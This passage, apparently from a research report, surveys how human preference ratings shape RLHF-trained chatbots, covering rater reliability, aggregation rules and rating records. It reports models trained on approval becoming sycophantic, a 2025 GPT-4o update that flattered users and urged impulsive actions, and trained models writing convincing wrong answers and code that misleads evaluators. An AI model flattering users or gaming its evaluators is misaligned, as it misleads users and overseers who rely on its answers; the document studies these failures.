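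These crowdworkers would have passed most quality checks. In an earlier part of the project, raters from the same website were paying attention, since more than 97% of the time they gave a lower score to an answer that belonged to a different question. Their agreement on factual errors was also respectable (AC1 of 0.64). But they also rated the misplaced answers less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts separately from relevance. A bad first impression apparently affected their other judgements.

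Even when raters notice a factual error, it may have little effect on their overall rating. Hosking and colleagues asked a separate group for overall quality scores and found that refusing a reasonable request lowered the scores far more than factual errors did. RLHF usually trains models on overall judgements like these.

The same study found that raters preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive. More recently, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that when people chose between four models' opening replies, each additional 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being chosen by 1.57. That would raise a 25% chance to about 34%. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so this preference is a mistake only when the extra text adds nothing.

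### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user when the facts don't support it. In 2023 the main question was whether raters encouraged it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. They estimated how each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices. The crowdworkers rewarded truthfulness, but matching the user's beliefs was also consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer they chose. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

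All five chatbots that Sharma and colleagues tested behaved sycophantically. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. These models are long out of date, and the experiment could not show how much of their behaviour came from raters.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agreeing with a user who is wrong from agreeing with one who is right, which is a good answer. Older work mostly lacked this distinction. To apply it, the researchers, most of them at Meta, had a model grade both how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. In a test on 299 examples, the model matched the majority verdict of three researchers 92% of the time.

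The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. HH-RLHF is Bai and colleagues' data from Anthropic, and Chatbot Arena holds votes from the Arena website.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
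| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and much of it is appropriate. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where visitors strongly favoured agreeable answers to moral claims that the grader judged invalid. When the claim had serious consequences, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. A developer cannot assume that votes from different sources have the same faults. This matters because some developers train on Arena votes, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron-Cascade 2.

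Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a reward model can learn the wrong thing from correct ratings. If most users in a dataset are right, raters will correctly prefer many answers that agree with them. The reward model could then learn to reward agreement in general, even when the user is wrong. Checking each rating would reveal no mistake, so the developer also has to check the mix of examples and include enough cases where the right answer contradicts the user.

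One possible reason for the bias is that raters share the user's misconception. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest that this is most likely when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, and predict that using separate raters would reduce the bias. Arena's visitors write their own prompts, which is consistent with this explanation. But Anthropic's crowdworkers also wrote their side of the conversation and showed much less of the bias, so authorship cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps people defend a claim more when they actually believe it.

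### PRISM-X

To see how training on such preferences changes a model, Kirk and colleagues used the PRISM ratings to tune two versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. One version learned from everyone's ratings together through DPO, and the other also learned something about each individual. They then brought back 530 people who had contributed ratings to PRISM two years earlier. Participants talked to both versions without knowing which was which, and also to the original Llama model and a model given only a written description of the participant.

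Participants preferred both tuned models to the original, rating the one trained on pooled ratings 4.3 points higher on a scale of 0 to 100 and the personalised one 5.8 points higher. Another model, GPT-5.4, then scored the conversations for four traits on a scale of 1 to 10. The last column shows how much higher participants rated a conversation for each extra point of a trait, with length and the other traits held constant.

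| Trait | Change in tuned models | Rating points per extra point of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | +0.46 | +4.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.3 |
| Seeking a relationship with the user | +0.63 | +1.1 |
| Committing to opinions | −0.11 | No clear effect |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough idea of what people were rewarding, with about 2.2 points for specific content, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. Most of the benefit from these traits came from specific content, which users should want, but a substantial part came from the other two, which they should not. The tuned models' opening replies were also 71 characters longer on average than those of the other two models, and adjusting for length removed much of the advantage of the version trained on pooled ratings.

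The trait figures are associations, because the researchers did not change one trait at a time. They also depend on what GPT-5.4 classifies as sycophancy. Still, the experiment goes further than the 2023 work, because it used people's ratings to train a model and then recorded the same people's reactions to it. Those reactions would have been a poor check on the model, since the participants liked the more sycophantic answers.

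### More convincing without becoming more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval teaches a model to make its errors harder to find. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and trained another to write programs. They then compared people's verdicts on outputs from before and after RLHF.

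For the questions, 35 people recruited through Upwork could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct verdicts. They knew the right answers, so they could distinguish approval from correctness.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
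|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained on ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed after training. The question-answering model invented more plausible quotations and statistics and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed every test its evaluators thought to write. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58%, but the trained model's looked better to the student who checked it. People spent as much time on the trained models' outputs as on the others, so laziness doesn't explain the results.

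However, the training itself had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the story. Training therefore had no way to reward true arguments over merely persuasive ones.

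When the critics gave the full stories to a newer model and the Arena-based reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They reran only this setting and did not repeat the human study. They also found that the programming setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code.

The critique does not undermine the finding that people with the story at hand approved about two thirds of the trained models' wrong answers, but it greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such models. A better reading is that training favours persuasion when the source of reward cannot check the facts. A reward model without the story is an extreme case, but a human rater with three minutes and no knowledge of the subject is in a fairly similar position.

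### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), users' ratings contributed to a failure in ChatGPT in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

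The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI did not say in either account how much of the problem came from the button-based reward and how much from the other changes.

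OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the update's sycophancy. The company tried the update on a small group of users, partly by counting their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences, and they liked it. But this test measured the same kind of approval that the new reward had trained the model to win. OpenAI's other tests also had good results, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

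Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good. In Coyne's terms, the thumbs ratings were evidence about what users liked in the moment, but they could not show whether a reply was true or good for the reader. OpenAI had no independent measure of that.

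### Time limits, training and expertise

Raters often know they lack the means to do the job properly. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. Many worked on Google projects through contractors such as GlobalLogic and Telus.

Of the 69% who had target times for their tasks, more than half said the targets were often too short for accurate work. One GlobalLogic contractor checked facts all day, with five minutes for each task. A Telus worker described having five minutes to review a video that could last three hours and losing pay for any extra time, so raters who took longer to work carefully would earn less per hour. Another worker recalled a manager on Google's rating projects warning that people would lose their jobs unless they finished tasks faster.

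Only 15% of respondents called their training highly effective. The study reports that 87% were regularly assigned tasks they had not been trained for, though this includes people who said it happened about once a month. 46% said it happened at least several times a week. A GlobalLogic worker described having to reach 97% accuracy using documents that did not cover many of the answers in the queue.

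Google's late-2024 rule against skipping specialised prompts probably made such errors harder to see. According to the study, the rule encouraged raters to rate the parts they understood, so the score for an answer about chemistry could depend on the introduction rather than the calculation.

The survey has clear limits. The organisations recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints. Some respondents rated search results or moderated videos. Respondents estimated the accuracy of their own work, and nobody checked it. The experiments support the survey's findings but are not conclusive. Hosking's crowdworkers earned 60 pence for each pair of answers and typically more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. Neither Hosking nor Wen varied the time allowed,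 so their studies cannot show how many errors a longer limit would have prevented.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that sustained strain from poor conditions may also change what raters reward, even when an answer has nothing to do with the user's beliefs. If so, tired raters would share a bias.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | What it helps with | How it fails |
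|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | Writing them, plus 10% more ratings if 20 go into every 200 | Careless or confused raters | Easy questions miss the errors that fool careful people |
| Pay tied to planted questions | The bonus, plus the gold labels | Low effort | Cannot supply missing knowledge or time |
| Experts | $25 for ten minutes at $150 an hour | Errors that need specialist knowledge | Experts also miss things when rushed or outside their field |
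| Sources to consult | Time to read them | Claims with a clear source | Raters skip them, or trust a selective quotation |
| AI-written critiques | Computation, and time to check each critique | Errors a rater would not have looked for | The critique may be wrong but convincing |
| AI raters | Computation and a set of human labels to test them | Volume and speed | They can share human biases or add their own |

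A common mistake with gold labels is to draw them at random from ordinary work. If 90% of answers are right, a rater who approves everything will match 90% of the gold labels. Making half of the planted answers wrong lowers that rater's score to 50%. Some of the wrong answers should be long, confident and agreeable to the user, because raters otherwise miss such errors.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied how to tie pay to planted questions. They argue that a good planted question has a nearly certain answer and looks like the rest of the work. If careful raters choose the expected answer 95% of the time, a rater who guesses on half the items chooses it about 73% of the time. If a bonus requires at least 17 expected answers out of 20, the careful rater earns it 98% of the time and the rater who guesses on half earns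 it 16% of the time. On questions where careful raters are right only 70% of the time, the rater who guesses on half is right 60% of the time, a difference too small to detect reliably with 20 questions.

Their analysis also suggests that adding planted questions brings diminishing returns. Because raters adjust their effort to the contract, the loss compared with an ideal contract shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of planted questions. Going from 25 to 100 questions would cut the loss by a little more than half. In an experiment on Prolific, planted preference questions revealed raters' behaviour better than the usual attention checks.

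The drawback of using questions with the most certain answers is that they are usually easy. A bonus based on them encourages effort, but Wen's evaluators did not lack effort. They had a bonus for every correct verdict and still approved most of the trained models' wrong answers to the story questions.

Wen's study also shows that expertise and access to sources don't guarantee correct ratings. The students knew Python, but their error rate on the trained model's programs was 46%. The story readers had the source but only three minutes to use it, and it averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. Experts and sources are worth paying for only if the developer also pays for enough time to use them.

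AI-written critiques are meant to save raters time by pointing them to a suspicious step. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had proposed several kinds of model assistance, including critiques, test cases and debates, but had seldom tested them on subtle, misleading errors. A developer can run that test by planting convincing false answers and comparing raters who see a critique with raters who don't. The test should also include some correct answers with mistaken critiques, to find out whether raters simply follow the model.

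Replacing the rater with a model is even cheaper, and Shapira and colleagues see it as one way to avoid inheriting human bias, but the evidence is mixed. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o simulated each participant, and sycophancy raised a model's chance of coming first about as much with these simulated raters as with people. Given a participant's real conversations, GPT-4o picked that person's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The participants' own scores matched their rankings 69% of the time.

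Instructions to an AI rater can make the trained model agree inappropriately more often. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points more common with the rubrics that emphasised these values. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. The result therefore shows a risk of careless rubrics but doesn't estimate the effect of AI rating in general.

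For factual questions, it is probably most sensible to have ordinary raters judge what they can verify, send the rest to experts who have enough time, and test everyone, including any model, with planted errors. A developer that can do only one of these should start with planted errors, because without them it cannot tell whether the other two are working.

### How a rating error appears in the model

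Small errors in ratings can become large ones in a model. Suppose that when a user states a false belief, 55% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with it and 45% prefer one that corrects it. The reward gap between the two answers is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If β, the setting that keeps a model near its starting point, is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 7.4. A model that agreed 20% of the time before training would agree 65% of the time afterward. If the raters had split 45 to 55 instead, it would agree about 3% of the time.

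This example treats all agreeing answers as equally good and all corrections as equally good. Shapira and colleagues show that, in the general case, gentle training increases sycophancy when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. Under stronger training, comparing averages can be misleading because a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards may outweigh the rest. If the starting model in the example agreed only 1% of the time, training would raise that to 7%, so errors in ratings do the most damage where the model was already unsure.

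To see how often real reward models favour agreement over correction, the researchers wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and had a model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the prompts where the reward models favoured agreement, and less common on the others.

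Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a user who is wrong. The penalty would be just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement. In the 55 to 45 example, it would be 0.2, the size of the reward gap. They did not train a model with this penalty, and applying it requires reliably detecting both the user's mistake and the answer's agreement with that mistake. A model could also learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

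Errors in ratings spread beyond the answers that people rated, because a reward model scores many answers that no rater has seen. Raters who overlook invented sources in history answers may therefore affect how a model writes about medicine. A developer can check for such effects by giving the model questions with known answers before and after training, and recording both its accuracy and how often raters approve of its answers. If approval rises while accuracy stays flat, training has made the answers more appealing to raters but no more accurate. If the answers have also become longer, more confident or more agreeable, that would suggest which of the raters' habits influenced the model.

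## Combining ratings that disagree

After a developer removes careless ratings and factual mistakes, raters will still disagree because they want different things from a chatbot. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so the developer needs a rule for combining conflicting ratings into one training signal.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied disagreements between raters in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two public datasets previously released with only the combined ratings. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, raters favoured different answers and at least one felt strongly. In the samples of these cases that the researchers read, length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%. Most of these disagreements therefore reflect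 raters' tastes more than errors in the answers, although MultiPref also contained many disputes over safety and how to refuse a request.

### One dispute, two rater pools

Suppose group X makes up 60% of a rater pool and prefers answer A to answer B 90% of the time. Group Y makes up the other 40% and prefers A only 20% of the time. The pooled preference for A is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%, which gives a reward gap of 0.49. If the model starts out writing both answers equally often, and β (the setting that keeps it near its starting point) is 0.1, the trained model writes A about 134 times as often as B. It therefore writes B, the answer group Y usually prefers, less than 1% of the time.

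Researchers call this preference collapse. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes a different training penalty, under which the model would write each answer as often as the reward model predicts people would choose it. In this example, it would write A 62% of the time and B 38%. The proposal is only for prompts with no single correct answer. Its drawback is that which answer a user gets is left to chance, so a randomly chosen rater would get the answer they prefer 53% of the time, compared with 62% if the model always wrote A.

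If the group sizes are reversed, so that X is 40% of the pool and Y is 60%, the pooled preference for A falls to 48%. The trained model then favours B by about 2.2 to 1, even though no rater has changed their mind. The result flips when X's share passes 43%, so a developer could accidentally settle the dispute by choosing where to recruit raters.

One remedy is to weight the ratings. If the model's users are split evenly between X and Y, the developer can give each group half the total weight, which puts the preference for A at 55% and the odds at about 7 to 1. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) applies a related idea to the PRISM ratings, using panels based on sortition (selection by lot, as for juries). This is possible because PRISM records its raters' demographics in detail, which public preference datasets rarely do.

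### Six rules

The table applies six rules to the same dispute, assuming that five randomly chosen raters judge each of many similar prompts and that β is 0.1. The averaging result also assumes that members of X score A half a point above B on average, and that members of Y score B two points above A on average.

| Rule | Assumption about disagreement | Result if X is 60% | Result if X is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
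| Majority vote | The minority is mistaken | A, about 10,600 to 1 | B, about 4.5 to 1 |
| Average the scores | People differ by degrees on a shared scale | B, by half a point | B, by one point |
| Keep every rating | Ratings vary randomly around one shared preference | A, about 134 to 1 | B, about 2.2 to 1 |
| Drop pairs without full agreement | Disputed questions have nothing to teach the model | A, almost always | B, about 55 to 1 |
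| Model the groups separately | Groups want different things, and the system knows who is asking | A for X, B for Y | A for X, B for Y |
| Protect the worst-off group | Each group has a claim that doesn't depend on its size | A and B equally often | A and B equally often |

A majority vote exaggerates A's lead before training begins. With five raters, A wins the vote on 72% of prompts, although only 62% of individual ratings favour it. Voting helps when the minority is wrong, because it cancels errors, but when raters disagree over values, it removes some of the evidence of their disagreement.

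Averaging takes account of how strongly people feel, which is why B wins even when most raters prefer A. It assumes that two points mean the same to every rater. It also rewards exaggeration, because a rater who always uses the ends of the scale has more influence.

Keeping every rating avoids both problems, and in Ali and colleagues' experiment it reduced toxicity more than a majority vote did. But a standard reward model fits one set of scores to all the ratings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that such models predicted nearly as large a gap between the two responses' scores in disputed pairs as in agreed ones, even when trained on every individual rating. The size of that gap was slightly worse than chance at identifying the disputed pairs.

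Dropping disputed pairs to remove a dispute can strengthen one side of it. In the example, only about 10% of the prompts get a unanimous vote, and 92% of those favour A. The public release of HelpSteer2 excluded pairs with high disagreement. A developer could instead drop the whole topic, but then the starting model and the training on other topics would determine the answer.

With separate models, people get the answer they prefer 86% of the time, the highest rate of any rule compared here. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for going further and learning each person's preferences, since no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral about values. Personalisation isn't neutral either, because the developer still decides what the system may learn about a user and which wishes it will refuse.

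A rule that protects the worst-off group makes the model choose between the two groups' preferred answers at random, with equal probability. Group Y then gets its preferred answer 50% of the time instead of 20%, while group X's figure falls from 90% to 50% and the overall figure falls from 62% to 50%. An answer that both groups liked would be much better, but the rule can select one only if the model has generated it.

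All six results depend on the 62% reflecting a real conflict. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that a prompt may have several acceptable answers, which a single combined target conceals. If most people in both groups would be content with either answer, the developer has little reason to protect anyone. It can check this by asking raters whether each answer is acceptable, as well as which is better.

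### What pooled training counts

With more than two answers, training a reward model on every rating makes it rank the answers by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for ratings that depend on something the reward model is not given, such as who the rater was. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

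A Borda count doesn't measure how much people care. In the researchers' example, a company trains a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its customers are wealthy and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Leaving out the grants makes the chatbot slightly better for the majority and much worse for students who need the money. Mentioning the grants has the higher average benefit, but the Borda count favours leaving them out.

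The Borda count does rank answers by their average value if hidden differences cause deviations from each answer's average that are independent across answers and follow the same distribution. Passing moods might roughly meet this condition, but information that matters only to poor students does not. The researchers also proved that no fixed procedure can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They note that giving extreme preferences less weight can be a safeguard, because catering to people with the most extreme wishes could be dangerous.

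Borda voting also gives raters a reason to lie. Someone who wants A to win and sees B as its main rival can help A by voting against B, even when B is compared with something worse. A paid rater with no stake in the outcome probably won't do this, but an organised group of users might.

### Near-duplicate answers

The dispute could also have a third answer, C, with X again making up 60% of the pool. Members of X prefer both A and B to C 95% of the time. Members of Y prefer A to C 30% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. In the whole pool, A beats B 62% to 38%, A beats C 69% to 31%, and B beats C 85% to 15%. A's average win rate is 65.5% and B's is 61.5%, so A gets the highest reward.

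Now suppose the model also wrote a near-copy of C. A's and B's results against C now count twice, so A's average becomes 66.7% and B's becomes 69.3%. B gets the highest reward, although A still beats every other answer head to head.

*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) gives a condition under which this reversal cannot happen. The condition is that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C by at least the larger of those two margins. The groups in the example break this condition because they rank the answers differently.

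*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that standard reward fitting is sensitive to near-duplicate answers and proposes a correction that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others. In the example, C and its copy would share one answer's weight, and A would lead again. The correction's guarantee assumes that each rater values similar answers similarly and that the win rates in the data match those in the population.

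They illustrated the problem with descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini, which also played raters with different interests. Adding near-duplicate descriptions changed the topic with the highest reward from romance to art under the standard method, but made little difference under theirs. The researchers say this doesn't show how often duplicates cause trouble in practice. The worry is still reasonable, because the answers usually come from language models, which tend to repeat themselves.

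A developer can also choose another voting rule by changing the loss, the formula that training minimises. *Differential Voting* (2026) develops losses that approximate two such rules. Copeland's rule ranks answers by how many rivals each one beats, and Kemeny's chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. Both would keep A in first place here, with or without the copy.

### How much value comparisons can lose

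*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses a measure called distortion to show how bad a loss like the one in the Pell Grant example can get. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang divide the highest average value that a model could have given users by the average value that the trained model gives them. A method's distortion is this ratio in the worst case, so a distortion of 2 means that users might get only half of the achievable value.

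They assume that each rater values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry formula. A number c sets how reliably people choose what they value more. (The paper calls it β, but it is unrelated to the training setting.) Suppose a rater values one answer at 1 and another at 0. This rater picks the better answer 73% of the time if c is 1, and 99% of the time if c is 5. If each rater makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

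(c / 2) × (1 + exp(−c)) / (1 − exp(−c))

This is about 1.08 when c is 1, and 2.5 when c is 5.

A small example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose one answer is worth 1 to a fifth of raters and nothing to the rest, while every other answer is worth nothing to that fifth and 0.1 to the rest. With c at 5, every comparison splits almost exactly 50–50, so the data don't show that any answer is better. Yet the first answer has an average value of 0.20, while each of the others has an average of 0.08.

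Standard RLHF can do worse than this unavoidable minimum. If nothing keeps the model near its starting point, the worst-case distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or about 6.4 when c is 5. If training does keep the model near its starting point, the distortion can grow exponentially with c. This happens when raters mostly saw comparisons involving answers that the starting model rarely writes. The reward model then fits those comparisons well but fits the ones that matter for the model's actual choices poorly.

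Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative method, achieves the minimum in all these settings. It searches for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. But if it were free to move away from the starting model, it would still produce only A in the two-answer example, because A wins 62% of comparisons. The minority who prefer B would never get it, even though the method has the best possible guarantee for the average user.

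These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers are typical of the starting model. The result is also disputed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of the field, lists a reply subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

### Max-min training

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presents a training method meant to protect the worst-off group of raters. The developer chooses how many groups to look for and starts with that many reward models. The method assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeats until the groups stop changing. At each step of reinforcement learning, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and trains the language model to raise that group's reward.

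The researchers also prove what they call an impossibility result. A model trained on one pooled reward must serve a group less well than a model trained for that group alone, and the minimum shortfall grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive. The proof assumes a fixed set of groups and rewards that are linear in known features. Calling this an impossibility result overstates it, because any single model, including one trained with max-min, must fall short for some group when groups want opposite things.

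In a test of the method, GPT-4 played two groups of raters with different tastes. A pooled reward model predicted 70% of the second group's choices when the groups were equal in size, 49% when the first group was twice as large, and 42% when it was ten times as large. The max-min model beat the untrained model 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. A model trained on the pooled reward at ten to one beat it 55% and 45% of the time, respectively. The method works on two well-separated groups of simulated raters, but real people may not fall into such distinct groups.

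Rewards for different groups also can't be compared directly. Adding ten points to all of one group's rewards would not change any of its predicted choices, but it could stop that group from ever counting as the worst off. The developer therefore has to put the groups on a common scale first, for instance by using how often each group gets its preferred answer, as in the table of rules. The developer also has to set safety limits beforehand, or a tiny group that wants dangerous answers could have as much influence as everyone else.

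### Tests on real ratings in 2026

Several teams have tested group-based methods on ratings from people, though mostly outside the training of chatbots. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extended the distortion results to systems that know which groups a user belongs to, even if the groups overlap. They used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured the results on held-out ratings. The worst-served group's best fixed mix of coffees would have given it 28% more value than it received with Nash learning, and 8% more than it received with their method. Their only ratings of chatbot answers came from a language model.

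*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) reports a similar benefit on MovieLens film ratings. Training that accounted for clusters of people with similar tastes raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.7% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served clusters from 12.5 points to 11.3. When the researchers assigned people to clusters at random, the gain disappeared.

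*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports the test closest to chatbots, which used votes from the Arena website to choose between whole models. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two randomly chosen groups of votes had a 42% to 47% chance of favouring opposite models, when about 50% is the most one could expect. The split was usually between English prompts and prompts in languages such as Chinese, Polish or Russian. A mix of models chosen to protect the worst-served group raised that group's win rate on new votes, with a modest loss for the best-served groups.

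*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), a study of prompt optimisation, found that the number of significant gains for the worst group depends on how many groups the researchers define and which test sample they draw. A developer should therefore define its groups before seeing any results and test on more than one sample.

### When to keep disagreement

Disagreement about facts, or from misread instructions, is worth removing because keeping it teaches the model, for example, that a wrong dose is right for some people. Disagreement about taste or values is worth keeping only if it is stable. Repeating questions, as Ghafouri and colleagues did, is a sensible first check, since a developer that models groups separately could otherwise mistake noise for a distinct group.

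*TASTE* (2026) tries to tell whether designers' disagreements about AI-generated graphics reflect factions or noise. It looks for cycles, in which most raters prefer one design to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Factions should produce more cycles than random choices would, and a weak shared preference should produce fewer. For all nine criteria, the cycle rate was at or below the 21% expected from random choices, and for four it was significantly below. *TASTE* concludes that the designers had a weak shared preference. But the test can miss factions of unequal size. Groups X and Y, for example, disagree sharply about A, B and C, yet their pooled votes contain no cycle.

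When ratings reflect a real conflict, removing one side can make a model safe but useless. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons for helpfulness, harmlessness, or both. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Training data and method | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Correctly picks the more helpful answer |
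|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness only | 4% | 50% (chance level) |
| Both, one score per answer | 25% | 68% |
| Both, a range of scores, judged by the low end | 13% | 66% |

The method in the last row keeps the disagreement. Its reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, and the researchers used the bottom of that range, so a very helpful but possibly harmful answer scored poorly. This halved the failures on jailbreaks but lowered helpfulness by two points. The conflict came from the instructions, but the same approach could apply when raters' values differ.

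This kind of caution has a bigger downside when the request is borderline. If A answers such a request and B refuses it, a developer that refuses whenever either group mostly objects will always choose B, and users will get the response they prefer only 38% of the time. That may be acceptable for instructions that could injure someone, but not for a joke that some people find tasteless.

The developer may also be unable to tell whether its cautious rule is working. On prompts where people disagreed about whether a model should comply or refuse, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that an AI judge preferred the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. Answers that asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request lost five of six comparisons. A developer that adopts a cautious rule therefore has to remove such prompts from its general capability tests or score them separately.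 Otherwise, a model that follows the rule will look worse than one that doesn't.

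## Recording who contributed what

Once a developer combines its ratings, the result no longer shows how people reached it. A 62% preference for one answer could mean that raters truly disagreed, that they were nearly indifferent, or that the guidelines changed halfway through the work. Readers can tell these cases apart with a rating record, which states who contributed what to a set of ratings and under which instructions and checks.

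At a minimum, the record has to link each training example to its individual ratings, each rating to the version of the guidelines the rater saw, and each decision to the person or team that made it. It should also include the raters' role (extension, evidence or authority), because the role determines how to interpret a disagreement.

Without the individual ratings, nobody can later try another way of combining them or check whether the raters were consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues could test the effect of removing inconsistent raters only because PluriHarms included each person's scores. If the record doesn't show which version of the guidelines raters used, a change in ratings caused by a new rule can look like a change in the raters' opinions. If it omits the decision-makers, readers may credit raters with choices that staff made, which is the mistake Coyne warns about.

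### From data statements to CrowdWorkSheets

In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018), Bender and Friedman proposed that researchers describe the people behind a language dataset, partly because developers often use one population's data to build technology for another. A public copy of their form, *datastatement template*, has a section on annotator demographics that also covers the people who developed the guidelines. This is useful for RLHF because the guideline writers may have more influence than the raters.

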